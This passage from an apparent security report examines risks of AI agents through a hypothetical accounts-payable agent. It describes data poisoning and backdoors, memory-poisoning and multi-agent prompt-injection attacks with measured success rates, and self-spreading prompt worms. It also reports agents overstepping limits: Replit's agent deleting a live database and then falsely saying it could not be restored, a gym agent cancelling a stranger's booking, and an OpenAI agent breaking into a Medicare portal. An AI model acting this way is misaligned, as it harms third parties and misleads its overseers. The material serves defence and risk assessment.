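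Churilov's earlier versions reported higher rates, partly because they counted some correct code as wrong. Python programs often load a package under a different name from its install name. For example, code that loads "skimage" is correct, although the package is installed as "scikit-image". *Names Can Hurt* (2026) has a similar weakness. It flagged 21.7 percent of the packages that local coding models recommended, but about half of the flagged names existed on PyPI. Some of these were suspicious lookalikes, but at least one was also the name of a genuine Mozilla project.

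Attackers have so far registered few of the invented names. Churilov accidentally left his list of names public for six months, then used the mistake to test whether publication attracted attackers. In that time, people registered packages under about 1 percent of the names, whether or not the names were on the public list. One of these packages contained malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it, though those attackers may have been targeting people who mistype package names. Each piece of generated code therefore currently poses little danger to a company. The danger could grow quickly, because registration is free and Churilov puts the cost of a similar search for names at about $1,160.

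### Poisoned training data

A supplier's model may also contain behaviour that an outsider put there. In data poisoning, an attacker adds text to a model's training data to change how the model behaves. The usual aim is a backdoor, a response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces research on poisoning to the early 2010s, long before language-model agents existed.

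An experiment that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025 contradicts a common assumption among researchers that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That requirement would make large models very expensive to poison. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. It trained the larger models on proportionally more text, so the largest received over 20 times as much as the smallest. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens.

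The backdoor was unreliable with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for models of every size. A model trained on those 250 produced gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. For the largest model, they were about 0.00016 percent of the training text. One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks.

The behaviour was deliberately narrow. If a supplier put such a trigger in an invoice, the wholesaler's agent would produce nonsense and a clerk would have to deal with the invoice, which would be a nuisance, but nothing would be stolen. An attacker would gain much more from a model that changed bank details when the trigger appeared, but the experiment did not test whether 250 documents could teach a model something so specific. It also did not test models as large as those that companies now rent. The researchers placed the documents in the training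 data themselves, whereas an outsider would have to get pages past a provider's selection and filtering.

A company that trains a model further on its own records has a more immediate reason to worry. If the wholesaler used 5,000 past invoices to improve its agent, suppliers would have written all of them, and one supplier could easily have sent 250.

### When the provider updates the model

The model itself is probably the component that changes most often. A company usually requests a model by name. Some names include a date and refer to one fixed version, while others refer to whatever version the provider currently serves. Eight of the 18 model names in Shaikh and Montaruli's study had no date, so a company that repeated their tests later with the same names might be testing different models.

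A newer version of a model can be much more or much less vulnerable than an older one. In the same study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 14.5 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 1.9 percent. Mistral Large 2 failed in 21.6 percent, and its successor, Mistral Large 3, in 43.7 percent. A company that switched from the older Mistral model to the newer one would have roughly doubled its exposure to these attacks, even if its tools, permissions and code stayed the same.

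An assessment of the wholesaler's agent depends on the model in the same way. After a model update, its list of paths would still be valid, because the sources and actions stay the same, but its estimate of how often hostile text succeeds would be out of date. An update that doubled the success rate would double the expected loss from hostile invoices, and the wholesaler would learn of the change only by repeating its tests.

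A blocklist of invented package names can also become outdated when a company changes models. In Spracklen and colleagues' study, 81 percent of the invented names were unique to the model that produced them, so a list of names the old model tended to invent might contain few of those the new model invents.

A company that requests a dated version of a model has time to test the next one before switching, but providers eventually withdraw old versions. Shaikh and Montaruli note that no provider guarantees a level of resistance to injection in its service agreement. A provider could therefore replace a model with one that is more vulnerable to injection without breaching that agreement.

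## Attacks that persist in memory or pass between agents

Suppliers can change some parts of the accounts-payable agent, and the agent itself changes another, the notes it saves to the vendor record. Hostile text in these notes can affect a payment months after the email that carried it. If agents exchange notes or messages, the text can also affect agents that never received the email.

### Document stores and persistent memory

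A document store holds files that other people wrote, such as contracts, policies and old emails, and an agent searches it for passages relevant to its task. An attacker can poison the store by getting one file into it, as the EchoLeak researchers did with an email. Persistent memory holds what the agent saved in earlier sessions. An attacker usually can't write to this memory directly, so he has to get the agent to do it.

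A poisoned file normally keeps its name, date and author, so an administrator can see where it came from and delete it. A memory is often in the agent's own words, with no record of its source. If a supplier's email claims that a collection company now handles its invoices, the agent might save "pays through a collection company". In later sessions the note will look like something the wholesaler knows, and it will remain even if someone deletes the email.

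Memory is also harder for an attacker to predict than a document index. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an index is typically static, while a memory system keeps adding records. A hostile record therefore competes with a growing number of others and appears at a different place in the context each time.

### Four stages from entry to action

An attack through memory has four stages. Hostile text enters the context, the agent saves it, a later session recalls it, and the agent acts on it. The chance that one hostile email does harm through one later session is

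P(harm) = P(entry) × P(saved | entry) × P(recalled | saved) × P(acted on | recalled)

where the vertical bar means "given that".

The attack can fail at any stage. The agent may save a summary that leaves out the hostile instruction, or save the instruction as a warning. A later search may not return the saved note, because memory systems usually select records by similarity to the current task. Even a recalled note has no effect if the task gives the agent no occasion to use it, for instance if a clerk asks only for a list of unpaid invoices.

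An attacker who gets a false note saved in an agent's memory once has many chances to succeed. Suppose that each new invoice from a supplier carries a 10 percent chance that the agent will recall the note and act on it. If the invoices are independent, the chance of at least one bad payment over twelve monthly invoices is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 percent.

### Nine models and six defences

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) measured whether agents saved planted instructions separately from whether they acted on them. Each attack ran over four sessions, and the software wiped the conversation history between them. In the first session, the user asked the agent to find compliance rules in a document store and save them to memory. The store contained two planted documents. One was a fake compliance memo requiring staff to forward all outgoing email to an outside auditor's address,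 and the other was a short configuration file containing the same address. Two ordinary sessions followed. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project status email. In every successful attack, the agent sent an email to the attacker's address.

The main experiment used nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and six of them came from the Qwen family. Each model went through 40 attack runs under each of seven conditions, for a total of 2,520. The agents saved a rule in every run, so the defences differed only in how often the agents later acted on it.

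| Defence | What it does | Attack success across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.6% |
| Two filters on the user's request | Remove irrelevant or suspicious text | 88.9% each |
| Classifier on retrieved documents | Removes documents that resemble known injections | 88.9% |
| Small model as judge | Reads each retrieved document and withholds any it considers malicious | 88.9% |
| Prompt hardening | Adds four security rules to the agent's instructions | 77.8% |
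| Memory sandbox | Removes the tool that recalls saved memories | 11.1% |

Almost every model failed in either all 40 runs of a condition or none of them, so 88.9 percent means eight models out of nine.

The filters on the user's request did not check the hostile text, because it arrived through retrieval. The two document filters did check it but classified it as a genuine policy. The judge had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version did no better. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged the memo in all 50 trials, with no false alarms on ten harmless documents. A document filter can therefore work with a good enough model, although one memo tested 50 times is weak evidence about other wordings. The apparent benefit of prompt hardening came from a single model, and Leong could not later reproduce the result that model gave with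 no defence.

Removing the recall tool cut attack success to 0 percent for eight of the nine models but raised it for the ninth, QwQ-32B. With no defence, QwQ-32B drafted an email to the attacker but never sent one. Without the recall tool, it sent the email in all 40 runs because it searched the document store again, found the original memo and followed its instructions. This result did not recur after a restart, so it is poor evidence about QwQ-32B itself.

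Other models did take the same route. With the recall tool removed, three models running on Amazon's servers got the instruction from the document store again and emailed the attacker in 13, 22 and 39 of 40 runs. In another test, GPT-5.1 emailed the attacker in 74 of 99 runs when it had lost only the recall tool, in none of 285 when it had also lost document search, and in none of 210 when the recall tool remained but reported that nothing was stored. A company that blocks a poisoned memory therefore also has to deal with the document it came from.

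It is largely unknown how much less useful an agent becomes without recall. Agents without it still attempted a simple email task in every run, but that task didn't need memory, and Leong did not test tasks that do. The wholesaler's agent would lose its notes on which suppliers send credit notes separately or deliver in parts. Under attack, Qwen-2.5-72B did not attempt the final email in any of its 40 runs, because instructions from another tool directed it to call the removed recall tool. A narrower filter kept recall but removed forwarding instructions and any email address that the user had not just supplied. It cut attack success from 100 to 0 percent on the three models for which Leong reports a result, though an attacker could get past it by encoding the address.

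The set-up favoured the attacker. The user asked the agent to save whatever rules it found, the store held only three documents, and the nine models had all failed in an earlier trial. The tools were also simulated. The experiment is a good comparison of defences, but its results can't be used to estimate how often such an attack would succeed against a company's own agent.

### Commercial models in the same test

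In October 2026 Leong ran the attack without defences on 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Seven emailed the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and another eleven did so in some runs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did so in 40 runs each, although they usually saved the attacker's address.

These three models had looked safe because they sent almost no email to anyone, as the user had asked only for a draft. When the user supplied the content and asked them to send the message, they included the attacker in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs respectively. The wording of the memory seems to have mattered. For GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5, the attack succeeded in 11 of the 17 runs where the memory was a plain instruction to forward email. It failed in all 23 runs where the memory contained a request for verification or a warning, or omitted the address. Three other Anthropic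 models saved the address in a few runs, but only inside a security warning.

These figures replace an earlier set that was invalid because a software fault discarded the attacker's rule when the agent saved it. GPT-5.1 emailed the attacker in none of ten runs with the fault, and in all ten after it was fixed. An assessor who gets a reassuring result from a memory test should therefore check that the hostile text was in memory.

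### Three other ways to poison a memory

Tian and colleagues attacked memory systems that automatically log every conversation. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, studied saved preferences about which tools an agent should use. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, tested two complete agent products, OpenClaw and Claude Code. They used models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, so their results for Claude Code don't describe Anthropic's models.

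| Study | Attacker's access | Models | Saved | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leong | Can put documents in the store | Nine open-weight models | 100% | Email to the attacker in 88.6% of undefended runs |
| Tian and colleagues | One message to the agent, plus a copy of its model | Mainly Qwen2.5-7B | Automatically | Recalled in 46.5% of later questions on the topic; 76.6% of those gave the attacker's answer |
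| Xu and colleagues | Ordinary conversation with the agent | GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97–100% | Risky tool used in 97–100% of tasks; steps in the wrong order in 53–69% |
| Huang and colleagues | Publishes a document and never contacts the agent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 73.7% in OpenClaw, 66.9% in Claude Code | Private data leaked in 55.5% and 81.7% of later sessions |

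All four studies used test environments rather than live business systems, and their percentages measure different things. The studies are most useful for showing where each attack tends to fail.

Recall was the weak point in Tian and colleagues' attack. Multiplying their two rates (0.465 × 0.766) gives a success rate for the whole attack of about 35.6 percent of questions. Recall was 61.4 percent for the first question on the topic but averaged 35.4 percent over the first fifty, as other conversations filled the memory. The method also requires the model's weights, which the researchers used to search for a short string that would steer the model. A string tuned on the 7-billion-parameter model had no effect on the 14-billion version, but one tuned on two smaller models together worked there 64.2 percent of the time. The attack only made the agent print a fixed insult, so it is weak evidence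 about attacks on payments.

Attacks planted as saved preferences worked much more reliably in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. When the software summarised each conversation before saving it, the share of hostile rules that reached memory fell to between 61 and 64 percent, but every rule that got through still took effect. Adding 100 harmless memories barely helped. Correcting the agent in conversation didn't help either, because it went back to the risky tool on later tasks in every trial. A clerk who tells the accounts-payable agent to ignore a false note should therefore also delete the note.

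The researchers also tried storing company rules separately from user preferences and instructing the agent to give the rules priority. The attack then succeeded in 2.8 percent of tasks with Claude on one software framework and 58.3 percent with the same model on another. It still succeeded every time with Gemini on the second framework. A company would have to test this defence on its own combination of model and framework.

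The attacker in Huang and colleagues' work comes closest to someone who sends the wholesaler an invoice, because he never sees the agent's replies. The leak rates appear to cover only sessions that began with the hostile rule already in memory. If so, multiplying them by the rates at which agents saved the rule gives a rough overall success rate of 41 percent for OpenClaw and 55 percent for Claude Code. Agents saved the rule less often from PDFs (62 to 67 percent) than from plain text (91 to 99 percent), possibly because the software marks extracted text as untrusted. On this evidence, the body of a supplier's email may be more dangerous than an attached PDF invoice.

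Huang and colleagues also tested reminding the agent, before and after the user's request, not to save rules from outside sources or act on stored ones without confirmation. For PDFs in the calendar task, the reminder lowered the rate of saving rules from 83.3 to 6.7 percent in Claude Code and from 53.3 percent to zero in OpenClaw. Once a rule was in memory, the reminder made almost no difference, and about 97 percent of later sessions still leaked data. A company that adds such a reminder after an attack would still have to remove the stored rules from memory.

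### One agent's output as another's input

When one agent passes work to another, hostile text can travel with it, as in the grievance office where a hidden refund order reached the paying agent inside a summary. The receiving agent's software can check that the message came from an approved agent, but this check doesn't show who originally wrote the words. The harness may even present the outsider's text as a user's request, which gives it more weight with the model than a supplier's email would have. The receiving agent may also have rights that the first one lacked.

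AppOmni, a business software security company, found a commercial example in ServiceNow's Now Assist, a platform for running agents on companies' business records. Agents on the platform can discover one another and divide up tasks, and the default settings group them into the same team. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, an agent with few privileges could recruit one with more. The Hacker News (2025) reports that an attacker could use this to copy company data, change records and gain further privileges. The attack could work even with the platform's protection features on.

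Aaron Costello, who leads this research at AppOmni, told The Hacker News that this was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" and not a bug in the AI, so ServiceNow's customers have to check their own settings. AppOmni recommends supervised execution, turning off the option that lets agents override supervision, and separating agents with different duties. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a product, announced on 19 November 2025, that blocks such attacks on Now Assist (AppOmni, 2025), but the settings it recommends are sensible even for customers who don't buy the product.

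The wholesaler would have the same problem if it added a help agent that answers suppliers' questions and can call the accounts-payable agent. Although the help agent would not have permission to pay anyone, its chat window would become a fifth source that outsiders can write to, and the number of paths to the accounts-payable agent's four actions would rise from 16 to 20.

### Prompts that spread themselves

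A hostile prompt can spread by making an agent copy it into output that other agents will read. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), two earlier projects demonstrated this: Morris II showed that such prompts could spread through applications built on generative models, and Prompt Infection showed them passing directly from one model to another. In both, researchers wrote the prompts by hand, and the infection did not outlast a session. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes an automated version that spreads between different agent products through files that persist between sessions. Clearing an agent's conversation would not remove the infection, because the agent could read the file again.

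*AgentWorm* (2026) reports an experiment with five models in an isolated testbed and concludes that current agent systems already have the features a self-spreading prompt needs. It predicts that the prompt would spread more slowly outside the testbed and succeed less often at each step, because real channels carry many other messages that make the hostile one less prominent in the context. Some operators also restrict which files an agent can write or require approval before it runs a command, and some platforms shorten or filter messages.

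The success rate at each step matters a great deal, because spread has a threshold. If each affected agent's output reaches c other agents, and a share p of them become affected, the average number of new cases per agent is

R = c × p

With 20 recipients and a 10 percent success rate, R is 2 and the number of new cases doubles at each step. At 4 percent, R is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. These figures are invented, but they show how a modest drop in the success rate could stop an outbreak. Limiting which agents can message each other could also stop one, by lowering c. The wholesaler's agent writes to hundreds of suppliers, so its c would be high if many of them used agents to read their mail.

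### From a note in March to a payment in June

Suppose the wholesaler's payment function accepts any account number. On 11 March, an attacker who controls a supplier's mailbox sends a routine account statement, with a notice that a collection company will handle the supplier's invoices from June and the company's account number. No payment is due, so the agent saves a note to the vendor record: "From June, pay via collection company, account ending 4471." The note omits that the only evidence for the change is an email.

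In April and May the agent retrieves the note and correctly pays the old account. On 16 June the attacker sends a copy of a genuine invoice for £18,400 with the new account number. The unfamiliar account would normally be a good reason to refer the invoice to a clerk, but the note is in the agent's context, so the agent treats the account as expected and schedules the payment. On 20 July the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

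Nothing in the payment log points to March. To trace the payment back to the statement, an investigator needs five records that share identifiers:

| Record | What each entry must contain | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Payment log | Account, invoice and an identifier for the agent's run | Which run made the payment |
| Memory reads | Run, note and the exact text returned | That the June run recalled the note about the collection company |
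| Memory writes | Note, exact text, date and run | That a run on 11 March created the note |
| Context log | Run, and an identifier for every text the model had read | That the March run had read the account statement |
| Mail archive | Full message with its technical headers | Which mailbox sent the statement |

The log of memory writes has to keep old versions, because the agent may have reworded the note in April. The records also have to last long enough. If the wholesaler deletes its context logs after 90 days, the entry for 11 March disappears on 9 June, a week before the payment.

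Looking for a suspicious sequence of calls is an unreliable way to detect these attacks. Leong reports from related work that harmless tasks often read a memory and then send a message, just as an attack does. Detectors that look for this sequence wrongly flagged between 24.7 and 57.6 percent of harmless runs, depending on the model. Recording each memory's origin would help to distinguish attacks from harmless tasks, and if one agent passes a note to another, the record of its origin has to go with it.

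Even complete logs establish only that the statement was in the context when the agent saved the note. Other texts were there too, and any of them could have contributed. In this case, the account number links the note to the statement, because no other text contains that number.

The investigator should then work forwards from the statement, looking for every note the March run saved and every later run that read any of those notes. Four of the nine models in Leong's main experiment saved the planted instruction under more than one name, and one of them stored the attacker's address separately from the rule. If the accounts-payable agent did the same, deleting the note about the collection company would leave the attacker's account number in the vendor record.

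## Failures that need no attacker

The wholesaler could lose money through its accounts-payable agent even if every supplier were honest and nobody had tampered with the agent's memory or tools. This section separates four kinds of accidental failure because each shows up in a different place.

| Failure | Example at the wholesaler | Where it usually first shows |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement that someone acts on | An email promises payment within 14 days, although the company's terms are 30 | A complaint from whoever relied on it |
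| Inconsistent treatment of equal cases | Two invoices each exceed their purchase orders by 2 percent, and the agent pays one and holds the other | A comparison of similar cases, because each decision looks reasonable alone |
| An action beyond the intended scope | A clerk asks whether a payment can be cancelled, and the agent cancels it | A log entry for a function the task didn't need, or a call from the person affected |
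| Runaway consumption | The agent and a supplier's automatic mailer answer each other all weekend | The usage meter or the bill |

### False statements that someone relies on

A language model produces a probable continuation of its context whether or not the context contains the relevant facts. If a supplier asks when the wholesaler will pay and the agent has not retrieved the payment terms, "within 14 days" may be the most likely continuation simply because many business emails contain it. The answer does no harm until someone acts on it, for instance by shipping more goods on credit. An invented package name likewise does no harm until a developer or an agent installs the package.

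A company may be held liable for its chatbot's false statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held the airline liable for one. Jake Moffatt had to fly after his grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such refund policy, as Fortune notes, and a page linked from the chatbot's answer gave the correct rule.

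Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it read as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He won about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

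The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on how the chatbot produced its words, so it would also apply to an agent's email. A supplier whose signed contract sets 30-day payment terms would probably find it harder than an airline passenger to show reasonable reliance on an email promising payment in 14 days.

Professional firms can also pass false statements on to clients. The AI Incident Database lists a case in which a report the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government allegedly contained AI-generated citations and a fabricated legal quotation.

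An agent's account of its own work can be false too. Paul Cragg of NormCyber told ITPro that an agent sometimes deletes data or bypasses a control and then reports that the task went fine. He advises companies to check results against system logs that the agent can't alter. If the accounts-payable agent reports that it has matched all 300 lines of an invoice, the log should show that it opened the purchase order.

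### Equal invoices, unequal treatment

Suppose the agent pays 90 percent of invoices that exceed their purchase orders by 2 percent, and refers the rest to a clerk. If each decision is an independent draw, the probability that the agent treats two identical invoices differently is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. A clerk who reviews either decision will find a plausible explanation attached. Someone would have to compare the two decisions to notice the inconsistency, and a supplier with two subsidiaries might do so before the wholesaler does.

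Random sampling is only one reason an agent may treat similar invoices differently. A note in the vendor record or the order of the invoice's lines can also shift the model's scores. Greedy decoding removes the random sampling but not these influences. It could even make the unfairness permanent, if one supplier's layout always tips the decision towards "hold" while another's never does.

Whether this inconsistency matters depends on what the company has promised. A wholesaler may pay a few suppliers three days later than others without much harm. A company that uses a model to decide refunds or credit limits would have more trouble explaining why two customers in the same situation got different answers.

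### Fifty steps in a row

Long tasks multiply small error rates. If each step succeeds with probability r and the steps are independent, the chance that all n succeed is

P(all succeed) = rⁿ

At 99 percent reliability per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 60.5 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent it succeeds 95.1 percent of the time, and at 95 percent only 7.7 percent. To complete 90 percent of such tasks, an agent needs about 99.8 percent reliability per step.

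The independence assumption is often wrong, because one cause can produce many errors. Suppose 1 percent of the wholesaler's invoices use a number format that the agent misreads at every step, and it makes no mistakes on the others. Its average reliability per step is still 99 percent, but now 99 percent of the tasks succeed, because all the errors fall in the same few tasks. For a given average reliability, the simple formula is therefore too pessimistic whenever some tasks are harder than others.

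A second agent that reviews each step will catch fewer errors if its mistakes are correlated with the first agent's. If each agent is wrong on 1 percent of steps and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on one step in 10,000. If both use the same model and all their errors come from misreading the same number format, the reviewer will miss every error, and the rate will stay at one in 100.

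Self-correction also changes the result. For example, an agent may reread an invoice when a total doesn't match. If it catches and repairs 80 percent of its errors, the effective error rate falls from 1 percent per step to 0.2 percent, and the 50-step task succeeds 90.5 percent of the time. But the agent may also "correct" steps that were right. If that happens to 0.5 percent of the correct steps, success falls to about 71 percent, and above roughly 0.8 percent, the agent succeeds less often than it would without the self-check.

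Self-correction also works only while the agent can still undo the mistake. It can reread an invoice, but it generally can't take back money that has left the bank. Suppose an agent makes an error at step 3 of a task, and step 49 is a payment. The error is harmless if the agent finds it at step 40 but expensive if it finds it at step 50.

### Measuring success on every run

An average success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that fails occasionally on every task from one that always fails on the same few. In 2024 the benchmark τ-bench, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, introduced a measure that does. It is called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), and it is the chance that all k runs of the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. In the benchmark, agents handled simulated retail and airline customers under written company rules, and each run was checked by comparing the final state of the database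 with the correct one.

With n runs of a task, of which c succeed, an unbiased estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If eight of ten runs succeed, for example, pass^3 is 56/120, or about 47 percent.

Two agents can each succeed in 80 percent of runs but differ in pass^8, the chance of handling the same invoice correctly in all eight of eight runs. If one agent has an 80 percent chance on every invoice, its pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. If the other always succeeds on four kinds of invoice out of five and always fails on the fifth, its pass^8 is 80 percent. The wholesaler should prefer the second agent, because ordinary code can send the fifth kind to a clerk.

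On τ-bench, GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in the retail part was below 25 percent. Those results are dated, since several generations of models have followed. The experiments by Shaikh and Montaruli on poisoned tools and by Leong on poisoned memories suggest that current agents often behave the same way from run to run, but both measured responses to attacks. An agent could respond to a planted instruction the same way every time and still handle part-deliveries inconsistently, so the wholesaler would have to measure pass^k on its own invoices.

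### How an agent exceeds its task

When a tool refuses a request, the model receives "access denied" as text, just as it receives "file not found", and may respond to either by trying another route. This persistence can help an agent find a file that has moved, but it is dangerous when someone has locked the file. Zack Korman, who runs the security company Embroidery, told ITPro that the risk rises sharply when a company gives an agent a long task with difficult goals and leaves it unsupervised.

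The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the term "specification gaming" for shortcuts that achieve the stated goal but defeat its purpose. An agent can also overreach by failing to follow an instruction.

### Replit's agent deletes a database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs applications from plain-language requests. He posted about the test publicly as it went along. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to live systems. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports Lemkin's claim that he had told the agent not to change code without permission.

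Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, so the case doesn't depend on the customer's word alone. In posts that Dhaka Stream quotes, he called it "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible. The agent evidently still had working access to the live database during the freeze, so the freeze was effective only as far as the model followed it.

The agent's false answer that nobody could reverse the deletion then made matters worse, and Lemkin seems to have believed it. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and Masad said there were backups and a one-click restore. A customer who accepted the agent's answer might have started rebuilding the data by hand or overwritten recoverable data.

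### A gym-booking agent removes a stranger

An Australian man named Andrew asked his AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It found that it could book him into classes several weeks ahead, well beyond the gym's limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and according to *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), he asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. The assistant tested the idea by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. The cancellation worked, and the assistant told Andrew that he had moved "from #4 to #3 already" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

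Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes Andrew's message as a request to move him, rather than a question about whether that was possible. The difference affects how much the instruction is to blame. In either version, he did not ask the agent to remove anyone. If he only asked a question, the agent answered it by experimenting on a live system. A clerk at the wholesaler could easily cause the same thing by asking whether a payment could still be cancelled.

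Andrew then asked the agent to put the other customer back, but it couldn't, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The booking software did not check whether someone cancelling a reservation owned it, but adding a person back required an authorisation that the agent lacked. An agent may be able to take an action but not undo it, so an inventory of its actions should record whether it can undo each one.

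The AI Incident Database's *Gym members* dates the incident to 30 April 2026, although the incident became public only in August. In a notice on 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) attributed the removal to specification gaming and advised people to approve an agent's actions, particularly those that affect third parties. The public account rests largely on Andrew's record of the conversation, and he works for a company that sells AI products. It is still useful evidence for businesses because he was using a publicly available model for an ordinary errand.

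### An OpenAI agent opens Medicare files

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to OpenAI's statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length, its models were supposed to answer such questions from published statistics.

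The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, at around 4 or 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the model had difficulty obtaining the figures, examined the site's source code and then went beyond what was public. It ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own.

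The portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that process individual claims. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The disclosure caused at least as much anger as the access itself:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
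|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, reads the email | 84 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI found the access only because it was reviewing old runs after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited to understand more of the facts first. He also accepted that sharing partial information would have been better, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

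The notice was inaccurate despite the extra weeks. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An earlier warning, even without more detail, would have given Services Australia more time to replace the credentials.

Services Australia hadn't noticed anything either. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would investigate why its systems had missed it. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions, but by October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. Few companies could afford such a search, so the wholesaler would do better to set alerts for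 a few actions its agent should never take.

The model was unreleased and had reduced safeguards, so the case is weak evidence of how often a model that the wholesaler could rent would break into a website. But it does show that an agent researching public spending can break into one without any hostile instruction in its context. The wholesaler's agent opens web pages to check suppliers' details, and some of those pages will refuse it access.

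### Runaway consumption

An agent that can't finish a task may keep trying, and each attempt usually costs more than the one before. The model reads the whole context at every step. If the context starts with b tokens and grows by g tokens a step, the total it reads over n steps is

total tokens read = nb + g × n(n − 1)/2

If an agent's context starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 a step, ten steps require 95,000 tokens in total, while 100 steps require 5.45 million, about 57 times as many. At a hypothetical price of £2 per million tokens, the cost rises from 19p to £10.90. Shortening the context and discounts for repeated text can reduce this growth, but the cost of a task that never ends will still rise without limit.

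In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a small flaw in coordination makes agents repeatedly replan and hand over ambiguous subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true. A flaw that at first only wastes resources can thus lead someone to act on false information.

A simpler version of this failure could occur between the wholesaler and a supplier. The wholesaler's agent emails the supplier to ask for a missing order number, the supplier's automatic system replies with a request for more information, and each reply starts a new task. At one exchange every 30 seconds, a 60-hour weekend would produce 7,200 exchanges. A limit on steps per task wouldn't stop the loop, because no single task would be unusually long.

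Repeated attempts can waste money as well as computing time. Suppose the payment system accepts an £8,400 payment but its confirmation arrives too late, so the harness reports an error. An agent that tries three more times could send £33,600 in total. A payment system that accepts each invoice number only once would reject the repeats.

### How an attacker can provoke an accident

An outsider who knows about these weaknesses can trigger them on purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe sponge attacks, which deliberately use up computing power, memory or calls to paid services. An attacker might email the wholesaler long invoices whose totals almost agree, so that the agent keeps rechecking them. If each email led to the 100-step task above, 1,000 of them would cost the wholesaler £10,900 and the attacker almost nothing. The attack would also delay honest suppliers'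 invoices. The emails need not contain any instructions to the model, so a filter for prompt injection would not catch them.

Inconsistent decisions also help an attacker, who can keep sending plain false invoices, or varying their layout, until the agent pays one.

He could also ask a supplier help chat leading questions until it falsely promised him early payment. *Moffatt* would help him less than it helped an innocent customer, because a claim of this kind requires reasonable reliance, and a transcript of twenty attempts to get the promise would count against him.

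An attacker would need more luck to provoke overreach. They could put a supplier's details behind a page that refuses access but has an obvious workaround. If the agent used it, the site's logs would record an intrusion from the wholesaler's account, and the wholesaler would have to explain why its software had broken in.

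## Testing a component whose behaviour varies

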